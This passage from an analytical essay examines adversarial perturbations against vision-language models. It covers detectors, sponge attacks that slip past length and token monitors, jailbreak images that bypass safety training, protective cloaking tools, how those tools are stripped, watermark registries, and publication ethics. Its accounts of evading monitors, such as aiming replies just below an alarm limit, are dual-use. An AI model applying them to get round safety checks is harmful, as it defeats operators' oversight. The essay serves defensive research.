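| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, CIFAR-10 | 5% | About 37% (estimate) | Yes |
| VALD, LLaVA | 4.0% | 99.1% to 99.8% | No |
| VALD, MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.7% to 99.9% | No |
| VALD, Qwen3-VL | 7.0% | 91.2% to 98.7% | No |

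VALD's figures come from three attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture, so they may not hold for attacks that force exact wording. One of the three, M-Attack, crops the picture at random while computing the perturbation, which makes the perturbation survive cropping. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops as their defence, LLaVA's descriptions under M-Attack scored 0.359 for agreement with the correct description, compared with 0.360 without any defence. Mixing the transformations raised the score to 0.673, but an attacker who knew about the defence could include the whole mixture when computing the perturbation.

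Both detectors rely partly on perturbations being fragile. A photographer wants her protective perturbation to survive compression and resizing, and one that does will also be harder for these detectors to find.

### When perturbed pictures are rare

Kadvil and colleagues report a precision of 1 for every attack, meaning that every picture the detector flagged was perturbed. But each test set contained only perturbed pictures, so these precision figures don't measure how often the detector would flag clean pictures, which are the majority on a real service.

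Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures a day, and one in 1,000 is perturbed. At its lowest detection rate on LLaVA, VALD would catch 99 of the 100 perturbed pictures. It would also flag 4% of the 99,900 clean ones, or 3,996, so only about 2.4% of the flagged pictures would be perturbed. If one picture in 100 were perturbed, that share would rise to 20%. To reach 50% when one in 1,000 is perturbed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At that rate, the detector for CLIP-style models would catch only about half of the perturbed pictures, even from an attacker unaware of the detector, if the bell-curve assumption holds that far out.

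The harm from false flags depends on what the service does with a flagged picture. Blocking every flagged picture would turn away nearly 4,000 innocent uploads a day. VALD only processes them further, which took about 21 seconds each in the researchers' timings. That adds about 24 hours of processor time a day to the 50 hours that the ordinary descriptions take. A careful service could handle the extra processing, but it shouldn't accuse anyone on the basis of a flag.

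### LightShed and public protection tools

Detection is much easier when the detector only has to recognise the output of one known tool. Glaze and NightShade are free programs that artists use to protect pictures from image generators. Glaze makes an artist's style harder to learn, while NightShade corrupts the training of a model that uses the pictures. According to the LightShed researchers' project page, people had downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times by 2025.

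Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, exploited the public availability of protection tools. Anyone can run a tool on their own pictures and subtract each original from its protected version to get the exact perturbation, so the supply of training examples is practically unlimited.

As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, LightShed trains a neural network to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the perturbation. The program then computes the entropy of the reconstruction, a measure of how varied its values are. A blank reconstruction has an entropy of zero. If half the values are 0, a quarter are +1 and a quarter are −1, the entropy is 1.5 bits. Above a chosen threshold, the program flags the picture as protected and subtracts the reconstructed perturbation:

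cleaned picture = protected picture − reconstructed perturbation

LightShed caught 99.98% of the pictures protected with NightShade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. That detection rate could mean one miss in 5,000 pictures. If the test also used 5,000 clean pictures, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.06%. In the example of 100,000 uploads a day, that would be at most 60 false alarms, few enough for the flags to be useful.

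Keeping the tool's code secret doesn't fix this. If the tool runs on a private server that accepts pictures from the public, a scraper can still upload pictures and collect the protected versions. Restricting the tool to trusted artists would help, but it would leave most people without protection. Varying the perturbation at random only helps if a network can't learn the variation. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* takes LightShed's success as a sign that existing tools produce a fairly narrow range of patterns, and suggests designing less regular ones.

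LightShed's published results are for tools that protect against image generators. ImageProtector, which makes vision-language models refuse to describe a portrait, may be open to the same approach, because a snooper can run its published method to make training pairs. At 45.6 minutes per picture, 1,000 pairs would take one graphics processor about 32 days, or eight about four days. That would slow down a private snooper but not a company. It is unclear whether ImageProtector's perturbations have enough in common for a network to learn to remove them.

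Detection alone might sometimes keep an artist's work out of the training data, if the company training an image generator discards every picture it identifies as protected. LightShed removes the practical reason to discard these pictures, because the company can clean them and use them. A company that does this has still learned that someone tried to protect each one.

### Signs in the model's answers

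Pixels alone don't show what a perturbation will do, because its effect depends on the model and the question. Running the model gives direct evidence for that combination. Some signs are easy to check automatically:

- The answer is much longer than usual for that kind of question.
- The model repeats a word or phrase many times.
- The answer stops only because it has reached the length limit, without an end-of-sequence token.
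- The model refuses a harmless question.

Each sign is more useful the less often it appears without an attack. Refusals looked like a reliable sign in the VMA tests, where models almost never refused questions about unperturbed pictures. But Wang and colleagues chose questions that the models normally answer, and real users also ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, which models may refuse without any attack.

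Checking whether the model did the task it was given works much less well. VMA's hijacking test tried to make a model do a different task from the one the user requested, such as describing a picture instead of classifying it. GPT-4o judged the attack successful in 24% to 81% of cases even when the pictures were unperturbed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between tasks, since a classification can read like a short description. A monitor that used this criterion would often raise false alarms.

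A service can learn more by asking additional questions about a suspicious picture, because VMA's perturbations often fail when the question changes. Judging by the *Attention Hijacking* tests, rewording the question once would expose roughly half of the attacks on LLaVA and 85% of those on Qwen2.5-VL.

The Attention Hijacking method mostly still works when the question is reworded, but it usually works on unrelated questions too, so a service could detect it by submitting the picture with the question "What is the capital of France?" The same question would expose most ImageProtector pictures. PIP, an older detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe, also uses irrelevant questions but examines the model's attention instead of its answers.

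An attacker who expects both checks would need a perturbation that works on every rewording of the likely question and on no other question. This is probably harder to compute than either existing kind, though not obviously impossible. The service also has to allow for models that answer two versions of a question differently by chance.

Other detectors examine a model's hidden states. *SALLIE* (2026) proposes one and describes research showing that harmless and malicious instructions become distinguishable in the intermediate layers. Two related methods, HiddenDetect and Representational Contrastive Scoring, use such differences to find images that get around safety training. These detectors may well miss attacks that involve no harmful request, such as those that force a refusal or an unusually optimistic reading of a share price chart.

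An answer can also look normal and still be false. For example, a perturbed portrait might make a model name the wrong birthplace in one fluent sentence with an ordinary length, ending and tone. To detect this, the service would have to check the claim against another source, or notice that the model gives different birthplaces for blurred or cropped copies of the portrait.

### Limiting the work

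An operator can limit the damage from a sponge example without detecting it. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering a computationally intensive stage from limits on the results leaving it.

The standard example of denial of service is an attack on an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians. The detector often proposes several boxes for the same object, and a later step compares boxes to remove duplicates. If that step compares every pair, 300 boxes need about 45,000 comparisons, and a perturbation that produces 10,000 false boxes raises this to about 50 million. Reporting at most 100 objects saves almost no computation, because the comparisons come first. Keeping only the best 300 boxes before the step limits it to about 45,000 comparisons, but may discard the box around a real pedestrian.

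A 1,024-token answer limit caps a vision-language model's work only if the software stops the model at that point, because the model runs once for every token. If the software lets the model finish and then shows the user the first 1,024 tokens, it limits only the results. Hidden Tail's extra tokens never appear on the screen, so the operator has to count every token the model generates, not only the visible words. That count also has to include the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which one innocuous-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

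Operators can also limit how much work each customer may cause. A limit of 100 requests a day allows a million tokens if every answer reaches 10,000. With a daily limit of 50,000 tokens, a customer who gets 100 ordinary answers of 100 tokens uses only a fifth of the allowance. But the person who uploads a sponge picture may not have made it, and five such pictures from a website would use up an innocent customer's allowance for the day. Gu and colleagues accept that work limits reduce usefulness and fairness, and don't present them as a universal remedy.

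Stealthy attacks exploit whatever a particular check leaves out.

| Check | What it exposes | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | Random tokens and nonsense | Hidden Tail, because the visible answer is normal |
| Length of the visible answer | VMA's answers of 10,000 tokens | Hidden Tail |
| Number of tokens generated | Hidden Tail | ChronoPatch, whose answers are only moderately longer |
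| Repeated phrases | LingoLoop | Verbose Images, which makes the text more varied |
| Response time | Hidden Tail and long answers | Small slowdowns on a service whose speed already varies |

Moderate increases in reply length are the hardest to separate from normal use. ChronoPatch made commercial models' replies at most 82% longer. If normal replies average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, a reply of 182 tokens is longer than about 95% of them, so an alarm set low enough to catch it would also go off for about one normal reply in 20. The search that Xing and colleagues designed needs only the length of each finished reply, so an attacker who has discovered the alarm's limit could use the search to aim just below it. The limit would still reduce the harm, because the attacker would have to settle for shorter replies.

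### Telling protection from attack

Once a service has established that a portrait is perturbed and makes the model refuse, it still has to decide whether to respect the refusal, ignore it or treat the upload as an attack. To decide, it needs a statement from someone it can identify.

A photographer could use a keyed watermark to show that she perturbed a portrait to protect it. She embeds the watermark with her secret key and gives the key to a verifier the AI service trusts. When the service notices that its model has refused to describe the portrait, it checks with the verifier for a known mark. If there is one, the service tells the user that the owner has asked AI systems not to describe the picture.

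A verifier that checks many owners' keys gets more false matches than an owner who checks only one. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the watermark made of random plus and minus signs falsely matches one unmarked picture in 19,000 per key, so a verifier with a million keys would find about 52 false owners for every unmarked picture. Raising the threshold to 0.77 would cut this to one false match per 1,000 pictures, but the verifier would then miss about 4% of marked pictures even before compression. It could avoid this tradeoff if each picture also carried an owner's number, because it would then have to try only one key.

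A registry would store information about the picture outside the file. The owner submits the protected portrait, and the registry records her name, the date, her purpose and a fingerprint (a short code computed from the picture). A service that finds a picture suspicious then looks up its fingerprint in the registry.

An exact fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it no longer matches once a website compresses the portrait. A tolerant fingerprint stays the same through compression and other faint changes, including hostile perturbations. An attacker could perturb the registered portrait again so that models describe the woman as convicted of fraud, then post the result. The registry would still list the picture as protected by its owner. To catch this, the service would have to compare the file with the registered version or check that the model's answer matches the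 purpose on record.

Attackers could also forge a keyed mark, either with a leaked key or by estimating the mark from several of the photographer's pictures. In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues list forgery among the countermeasures an informed adversary may use, and write that claims of protection fail most often against such adversaries.

An attacker may not need to forge a mark or registry entry. The seller who perturbed photographs of his own cracked phone can truthfully register them as his own and give privacy as his reason. Someone who posts an abusive picture can register it with the same reason to keep a moderation model from examining it. A stranger could register the photographer's portrait before she does. A mark or registry entry is good evidence of who made a statement and when, but weak evidence that the stated purpose is true.

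Services can reduce the incentive to cheat by limiting what a registration can do. A registration could make a chatbot decline to describe a portrait to a member of the public and explain why. It should never switch off moderation, stop a buyer or insurer from examining a picture offered as evidence, or exempt an upload from work limits. Registering would then only show buyers that the seller doesn't want AI systems to examine his phone, which would put most of them off.

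A registry helps only with services that consult it. A service willing to respect the photographer's wishes could follow a plain notice attached to the picture, so she wouldn't need the perturbation. A snooper who runs an open model on his own computer won't consult any registry, so only the perturbation can hinder him. Registration is still useful to a photographer who perturbs her pictures to stop such snoopers, because it lets an honest service see why her picture has strange effects before it suspends her account.

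## Removing a perturbation: why protectors and attackers face different odds

A photographer who perturbs a portrait so that vision-language models refuse to describe it gets one attempt, before she posts the picture. Anyone with a copy can then add noise to it, shrink it, run it through a diffusion model or switch to another vision-language model, and can keep trying for years. Someone who uses the same kind of perturbation to make an insurer's software fail is better placed, because he picks the target, sees whether the file works and can upload another if it doesn't.

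### One attempt against many

In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues write the condition for a cloak as F(g(x̃)) ≠ y: the unwanted model F must fail to produce the answer y from the protected picture x̃ after any editing g. An attacker could write down the same condition. The difference is who chooses F and g, and when. The photographer commits to x̃ first, and the snooper then chooses the model and the editing, so she needs

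one x̃ such that F(g(x̃)) ≠ y for every F and g the snooper might try

An attacker needs one x̃ that works once on the model in front of him.

If a perturbation has a 90% chance of withstanding each combination of model and editing, independently of the others, the picture has a 35% chance of still being protected after a snooper's first ten attempts and a 4% chance after 30. An attacker whose uploads each have a 10% chance of working has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, since a perturbation that survives one amount of noise will probably survive a slightly different amount. The calculation is more accurate for a snooper who tries very different methods.

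Failure is also worse for the protector. An attacker whose perturbation is removed loses one file, but once the snooper has found the photographer's home address, improving her protection later won't help.

Some attackers, like protectors, can't choose which model their images reach. One example is a person who posts a sponge picture on a website and waits for strangers to upload it. He can post a thousand such pictures, though, and needs only a few of them to work.

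The survey grades evidence for protective methods on three criteria. The last column applies them to ImageProtector, which makes open models refuse questions about a picture.

| Axis | Grades, from least to most demanding | ImageProtector |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Access to the target model; access to shared parts, such as a public image encoder; surrogate models only | Access to the target model |
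| Survival after release | No editing; routine compression and resizing; countermeasures aimed at the protection | Noise and purification, which largely defeat it |
| Readiness for use | Laboratory tests; tests on outside systems, such as commercial services; sustained use | Laboratory tests |

Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about protective perturbations. They argue that every model trained by gradients has the same kind of blind spot, that a decade of new architectures and larger models has not removed it, and that the protective approach will therefore extend to future systems. The premise looks sound, but it helps attackers more than protectors. A new model may well have blind spots, but not the ones exploited by a portrait posted three years earlier. An attacker can compute a new perturbation for the new model, while a photographer can do so for her next portrait but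 not for copies of the old one on other people's computers.

### Models the owner did not plan for

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested transfer on more than 40 open vision-language models, using images designed to bypass safety training. An image optimised against one or several models worked on those models but rarely on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Transfer was partial, and occurred only between nearly identical models, such as two training stages of a single model. The photographer can therefore hope that her perturbation will affect models closely related to the ones she planned for, but she can't expect it to force a refusal from an unrelated model released next year.

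Protecting an image against more models takes much more computation. For ImageProtector, Shao and colleagues set a limit of 2,500 rounds when they optimised one perturbation against two models, and 4,500 rounds for three or four. With a single model, refusal rates for general questions peaked at about 1,500 rounds. If every run used its full limit and all the models took equally long, four models would need 4 × 4,500 = 18,000 passes instead of 1,500. This twelvefold increase would raise the time per portrait from 46 minutes to about nine hours.

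Making the perturbation stronger, and therefore more visible, doesn't guarantee better protection either, at least with ImageProtector. Its refusal rate peaked at a budget of 8/255 and fell at larger budgets, probably because the search fitted its practice questions too closely, according to Shao and colleagues.

In the main text of their paper, Wang and colleagues concede that VMA transfers poorly but give no figures from their robustness and transfer tests, which are in the appendices.

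### Compression and resizing

Much of the editing that weakens a perturbation is not meant to remove it. Websites compress and shrink uploaded pictures to save space, and vision-language models usually resize them again.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of a step size. If the step is 20 and a perturbation has added a pattern with strength 7, rounding removes it. A strength of 14 becomes 20, so compression occasionally amplifies part of a perturbation. The steps are usually largest for the finest patterns, which people notice least and which the search for a perturbation can use. In one laboratory's tests, mild compression disabled all the trigger images made with PLA, the method for identifying copied models.

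Shrinking a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 averages each block of 16 pixels into one. If a perturbation moves each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels at random, the average typically moves by only 8/√16 = 2 levels, but if it moves all 16 in the same direction, the average moves by the full 8. A protector can therefore use coarser patterns to make a perturbation that withstands shrinking, but people notice coarse patterns more easily on smooth surfaces such as skin or sky.

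These operations take a snooper almost no effort. ImageProtector's tests used small pictures, so they don't show how well its perturbations would work on a full-size portrait after a website compresses it and a model shrinks it.

### Noise and purification

Shao and colleagues tested methods that a snooper might use on purpose. Using LLaVA-1.5 and questions about everyday photographs, they measured how often the model still refused questions about protected pictures after treatment, and how often it answered correctly about clean pictures given the same treatment.

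| Countermeasure | Refusals, protected pictures | Correct answers, clean pictures | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | 92% | None |
| Random noise, σ = 0.02 | Nearly 0% | About 80% | Not reported |
| DiffPure, one step | Below 20% | 82% | 8.0% |
| DiffPure, two steps | Nearly 0% | 78% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training, three epochs | About 60% | Much lower than 92% | None, but training is costly |

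The noise test adds a random amount to every colour value. If values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a σ of 0.02 typically changes each value by about 5 brightness levels, less than the 8 that ImageProtector may use.

Surprisingly little noise stops the refusal. Under Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples, a perturbation of 8 levels on 150,528 equally weighted colour values would have about 600 times the effect of this noise, so the refusal should easily survive. The linear explanation is evidently incomplete for forced refusals. The search probably found a small, unusual region of pictures, and a random step in almost any direction leads out of it.

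DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean the picture. The program first blends the picture with noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is a number slightly below 1 that gets smaller with every step. The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise, replacing lost detail with whatever its training makes likely. If there is too little noise, part of the perturbation survives, but too much noise makes the model fill in false details, which may change a house number or a street sign. In the ImageProtector tests, two DiffPure steps removed nearly all refusals but left LLaVA slightly less accurate than plain noise did, so plain noise, which takes less computation, worked at least as well.

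Shao and colleagues conclude that these countermeasures don't fully cancel the protection without noticeably reducing accuracy or efficiency. That is a reasonable concern for a company that would have to treat every customer's picture, even though most are unperturbed. A snooper loses much less, because his program can ask about the original picture first, then add noise and ask again only if the model refuses.

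Suppose he has 1,000 pictures, 50 of them protected. Without a countermeasure, the model answers about 876 questions correctly, nearly all of them about clean pictures. With noise on every picture, it answers about 800 correctly. If he adds noise only after a refusal, about 44 of the 50 protected pictures get a second attempt, and the total rises to roughly 910 with 4% more queries. This estimate assumes that the model does as well on protected pictures with noise as on clean pictures with noise, which Shao and colleagues did not measure. What remains of a perturbation could still mislead the model without causing a refusal.

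A refusal is thus an awkward target output for a protector, because it prompts the program to try something else. A fluent false description wouldn't prompt that, but it could deceive a follower who is blind or attach false claims to the person in the picture. Changing the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't help the snooper. ImageProtector's refusal rate stayed between 86% and 89% at every setting the researchers tried.

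A protector who expects noise can include it in the search. Instead of making a refusal R likely for the exact picture, the program would look for the perturbation δ that maximises

the average of log P(R | g(x + δ), question) over many edits g

where g might be random noise, compression, cropping or resizing. M-Attack's random crops already serve attackers in this way. With ten edited versions in every round, ImageProtector's 46 minutes per portrait would become more than seven hours. She would also be spending the same small budget on more requirements, so each refusal would probably become less reliable. ImageProtector's objective includes no such edits, and the snooper can still choose one that she left out.

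### What happened to artists' tools

Tools that protect art from image generators have faced this problem for longer, because many artists use them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Hönig and colleagues examined three, including Glaze, and found that low-effort, ready-made processing was enough to get around them. One of the simplest methods was upscaling, in which a neural network enlarges a picture and redraws its fine detail. In a user study, people compared imitations made from protected and unprotected art, and the researchers concluded that an imitator could bypass all three tools.

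LightShed trains a network to recognise a particular tool's output, but these results don't depend on such training. An imitator who has never heard of Glaze might upscale a picture just to make it sharper. The makers of a protection tool can release a stronger version, but it will protect only pictures that artists haven't posted yet.

Protective noise can help the person it is meant to hinder. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested several protection methods on photographs and artworks. In most cases a diffusion model still produced a good edit that closely followed the written instruction, and the paper suggests that the noise may strengthen the link between the instruction and the result. A plausible reason is that an editing model balances the picture against the instruction, so noise that obscures the picture's content gives the instruction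 more influence. Such noise might still help a painter hide her style, but it wouldn't help someone trying to stop a stranger from putting her portrait into an invented scene.

### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training acts on the model instead of the picture. In its standard form, a developer repeatedly computes the worst perturbation for each training picture and then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly anyway:

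min over weights, average over examples, of max over |δ| ≤ ε, of −log P(correct answer | x + δ, question, weights)

If finding each worst perturbation takes ten gradient steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The model also tends to become less accurate on ordinary pictures, since it can't rely on faint details that are sometimes informative.

Shao and colleagues tested a much smaller version, in which a snooper collects protected pictures and fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 on them. They trained the projector and the language model, but not the image encoder, on 50 pairs of pictures and questions and tested on another 50. After three passes through the training data, the model still refused about 60% of the time, and its accuracy had fallen considerably. A snooper would do much better with random noise. But fifty examples and an unchanged encoder are a weak test of what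 a developer with a large budget could achieve.

Operators have tried defences that use fewer resources, but Wang and colleagues write that most of those designed for vision-language models target jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safety training. BlueSuffix, for example, purifies the picture and the text separately before they reach the model.

### A theorem about watermarks, defences and attacks

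Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. The theorem uses "watermark" in a different sense, so it is not a law about protective perturbations.

The proof describes games between two players, Alice and Bob, who each have limited computation. A task consists of a source of inputs and a correct yes-or-no label for each input. Here, ε is the error rate of a good classifier, such as 1%, rather than a perturbation budget.

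To watermark a classifier, Alice trains it to an error of at most ε, prepares secret test questions and gives the classifier to Bob. The scheme works if Bob, even with the classifier, gets more than 2ε of her questions wrong, while someone who trained a model independently would get at most 2ε wrong. Bob must also be unable to tell her questions from ordinary ones. If ε is 1%, for example, answers with more than 2% errors identify Alice's classifier. Bob must be limited to much less computation than Alice, because otherwise he could discard her classifier and train his own.

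In an adversarial defence, Bob trains the classifier and Alice sends him inputs designed to fool it. The defence works if the classifier gets at most a fraction 7ε of them wrong or Bob detects the attack. He must also not raise the alarm over ordinary inputs.

In a transferable attack, Alice sends Bob inputs that look ordinary, but every classifier he could train misclassifies more than a 2ε fraction of them, even though he has enough computation to learn the task well.

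The proof starts from a contest in which Alice tries to plant a watermark and Bob tries to remove it. Each player has finitely many strategies, so the contest has an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy. If Bob does well at equilibrium, he can turn his removal strategy into a defence. He trains a classifier, runs the removal strategy on every batch of inputs, and reports an attack if the strategy detects one or if its answers differ too often from the classifier's. If Alice does well, she has a watermark when independently trained models can answer her questions, and a transferable attack when no model of the permitted size can.

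Głuch and colleagues built a task in which inputs can fool everyone and still look ordinary. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the examples are encrypted in a way that lets people compute on them without reading them. Alice learns roughly where the line is, picks points close to it and encrypts them. Bob can't tell these from other encrypted points. Suppose ε is 1% and Bob has enough computation to reduce his error on ordinary inputs to 0.1%. His few errors all lie near the line, where Alice draws her points, so he gets about 10% of her encrypted points wrong. Half of her inputs are encrypted, so his error across all her inputs is about 5%, well above the limit of 2%.

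Nobody has shown that describing photographs is a task of this kind. Głuch and colleagues also prove that a transferable attack can exist only if the task is hard enough to yield a building block for cryptography. Some simpler tasks have both a watermark and a defence, so the theorem doesn't force a choice between them.

The theorem by Głuch and colleagues doesn't directly cover marks on pictures. Its watermark is built into a classifier's behaviour and appears as wrong answers to secret questions, so it is related to trigger images, not to a signature hidden in a painting. The theorem also assumes a single correct label, whereas a photograph has many acceptable descriptions, and they only discuss possible extensions to models that generate text. Finally, Alice may choose any inputs that look ordinary, while the photographer has to work with the portrait she has and stay within a few brightness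 levels of it.

The theorem's transferable attack is closest to what she wants, a picture on which every model fails and which no one can recognise as unusual. But the theorem counts a defence as successful if Bob raises the alarm instead of answering. That would suit her well if raising the alarm meant that the service declined to describe the portrait, but not a developer who uses trigger images to test a suspected copy of her own model.

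The paper also offers a rule of thumb that a defender who uses about T² units of computation can build a defence against an attacker limited to T units, whenever such a defence exists under the theorem's assumptions. An attacker's 46-minute search against a vision-language model, on a processor that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The square of that is nearly 10³⁵, far more than any developer has used to train a model. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why defences may be out of reach than for building one.

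### A hardened model ignores protective perturbations too

Adversarial training treats protective and malicious perturbations alike. The maximum in its objective covers every δ within the budget, including both a photographer's refusal pattern and a saboteur's. If a developer succeeded in making a model answer correctly for every picture within 8/255 of the original, no ImageProtector picture with that budget could make the model refuse. The photographer would have to use larger changes, which people would see.

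*VEAttack* (2025) supports the first half of this argument. It describes an attack that needs access only to the image encoder, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and reports that a more robust encoder makes the whole vision-language model more robust. A company could therefore make products built on an encoder harder to disrupt by hardening the encoder alone.

More encouragingly for protectors, the same research found that perturbations computed against robust encoders were stronger on other models. This may be because the search can't exploit the quirks of a hardened encoder and has to change features that many models rely on. If the photographer used such an encoder as her surrogate, her perturbations might work on more of the ordinary models that snoopers run. Attackers can do the same, and the gain would shrink as more developers harden their models. The method would also help more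 with making models misread a picture than with forcing an exact refusal, which transfers much less well.

Hardening may also affect the marks that identify models. Some developers plant backdoors, or hidden behaviours, in their models as proof of ownership. Głuch and colleagues cite work in which randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, inadvertently removed backdoors. They also cite studies that found that training a model to resist certain attacks can make it more vulnerable to backdoors, which could make such marks easier to plant. The effect on these marks therefore probably depends on the type of hardening.

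Developers have strong reasons to harden their models. Perturbed images can make a moderation system miss most of the unsafe pictures it would otherwise catch, and agents that read web pages constantly process images from strangers. No developer has yet made a leading model fully resistant, so protective perturbations will keep working against some models. But the photographer depends on a flaw that companies are trying to fix for safety. If a snooper downloads a hardened model next year, all the portraits she perturbed before then could become readable at once, and she would have no way of knowing.

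## Does the protective use justify the method? Publication and the law

Wang and colleagues present VMA as useful for both attack and protection, but they don't argue that the protective use makes up for the harmful ones. Someone who wants to defend developing and publishing such a method on that ground needs three premises:

1. The same method can protect people as well as harm them.
2. The protective use works for the people who need it.
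3. Publishing the method adds little to what attackers can already do.

### One method, any target

The first premise is true, since ImageProtector shares its objective with an attack that Shao and colleagues published two years earlier.

However, this also counts against the argument, because if changing one line of text turns a protective program into an attack, nobody can release the protection alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) defines its field as using lessons from attacks to solve problems that harm people or to enable beneficial applications, without introducing new kinds of societal harm. A program that accepts any target text has trouble meeting the last condition, whatever its author intended.

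The premise also doesn't show that protection requires every experiment in the VMA paper. A researcher who only wanted to stop models from describing paintings wouldn't need to make them produce false biographies or bypass their safety training. Those experiments need a separate justification, such as warning developers about a weakness.

### Does the field neglect beneficial attacks?

Some researchers think the larger problem is that too few people develop protective uses. In *Adversarial for Good*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined 91 papers on adversarial machine learning from NeurIPS 2020, a leading conference that had just begun to require a statement on each paper's wider impact. Of the 91 papers, 88 included one.

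| What the 88 statements contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Mainly restated the paper's conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Discussed a negative effect | 45 |
| Treated making models robust as a goal in itself | 62 |
| Described attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |
| Rejected that view of attackers and defenders | 8 |
| Considered the ethics of doing the research | 5 |

Albert and colleagues conclude that most of these researchers assume a model deserves protection, whatever its owner uses it for. Researchers who assume this are unlikely to think of building a tool that helps people resist face recognition.

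The evidence for this is reasonable but narrow. The four authors did the coding themselves and found the papers by searching titles for terms such as "robust" and "attack", which probably favoured papers about making models robust. They also covered only one conference, and Fawkes, the best-known protective tool of that year, appeared elsewhere, at a security conference. Zhang and colleagues' survey shows that protective work has since grown into five research communities. The complaint about neglect is therefore weaker in 2026 than in 2021, although Zhang and colleagues add that most protections have faced only static or weakly adaptive adversaries.

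Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) defend such tools in *POTs*. They propose "protective optimization technologies", which let people affected by a system change its behaviour from outside. They argue mainly that the company running a system may have no incentive to fix the harm it causes, and also that the affected people know that harm best.

One example from Kulynych and colleagues uses an attack to help people whom a bank wrongly refuses loans. In a simulation with 1,000 real credit records, volunteers take out and repay carefully chosen loans, which become training data when the bank next retrains its model. Ten such loans, 1.25% of the training data, led to nine fewer wrongful refusals among applicants with little money in their accounts. But the bank also approved more loans that borrowers wouldn't repay. The researchers acknowledge this and describe it as shifting the harm to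 the bank.

They also acknowledge that companies may call such tools gaming, and that if several groups deploy them against one another, the group with the most knowledge and money will probably win. Their best argument for the photographer is that a protective tool can be worth using even if it fails, because a company that works around it reveals what it is willing to do. But a snooper working on his own computer reveals nothing, so this benefit depends on someone noticing the workaround.

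### When weak protection is worse than none

The second premise is the weakest. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter portraits so that a face-recognition model trained on them fails to recognise the person in later, unaltered photographs. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a training method published in March 2021 defeated it. The researchers argue that such tools can leave people with less privacy, because some users who would never have posted their pictures do so believing they are safe.

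The harm a protective tool does when it fails depends on what proportion of its users post images only because they trust it, which nobody knows. Suppose 1,000 people use a tool, of whom 900 would have posted their portraits anyway and 100 post only because they trust it. The tool helps the 900 when it works and harms the 100 when it fails. If each person counts equally, it does more good than harm as long as it works for over 10% of users. If half the users post only because they trust it, it has to work for over 50%.

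Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, make the same objection to artists' tools. In their user study, people chose between imitations made from protected art and imitations made from unprotected art, so a 50% preference for the former would mean that protection made no difference. Even with no attempt to get around Glaze, people preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between their program for training the image generator and the one Glaze's developers had used. With their best method for removing the protection, the median preference was above 40% for all three tools they tested.

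Protection also varied a lot among the ten artists in the study, and the tools gave artists no way to check how vulnerable they were. This is a serious problem because artists can't rely on an average when deciding whether to post a picture. The study was limited by using online workers as judges, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in research that exposed the tools' weaknesses.

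When an earlier group claimed to remove Glaze's protection, Glaze's developers ran that group's code and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). According to Hönig and colleagues, one limitation was that the method worked poorly on artists who weren't already famous. Hönig and colleagues' own best method did about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). In a note on this later attack, Glaze's developers report that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists.

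People may still have good reasons to use a weak tool. According to *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024), the law is moving too slowly and some artists have found that poisoning their pictures is the only way to protect them. A perturbation can stop someone who runs a standard program on thousands of pictures and doesn't check the failures. The second premise holds if it claims only this much and the tool's makers tell users to post nothing they couldn't bear to see exposed. It doesn't hold for a photographer who needs to keep her sitter's address from a determined stalker.

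### What publication adds

The third premise is well supported for VMA, since published attacks could already force a model to output exact text. VMA gives an expert a faster and more reliable search. Someone with less skill may gain more from a ready-made program, and Wang and colleagues link to theirs in the abstract.

In one short paragraph on negative social impact, Wang and colleagues mention harmful content, privacy breaches and the manipulation of agents, and call for new attack and defence strategies, but don't discuss the released code. In a separate paragraph on limitations, they write that they will work on better transfer and on black-box attacks. This is a normal research goal, but poor transfer currently keeps attackers from forcing exact sentences on commercial models. If the work succeeds, the third premise will be much harder to defend in the next paper.

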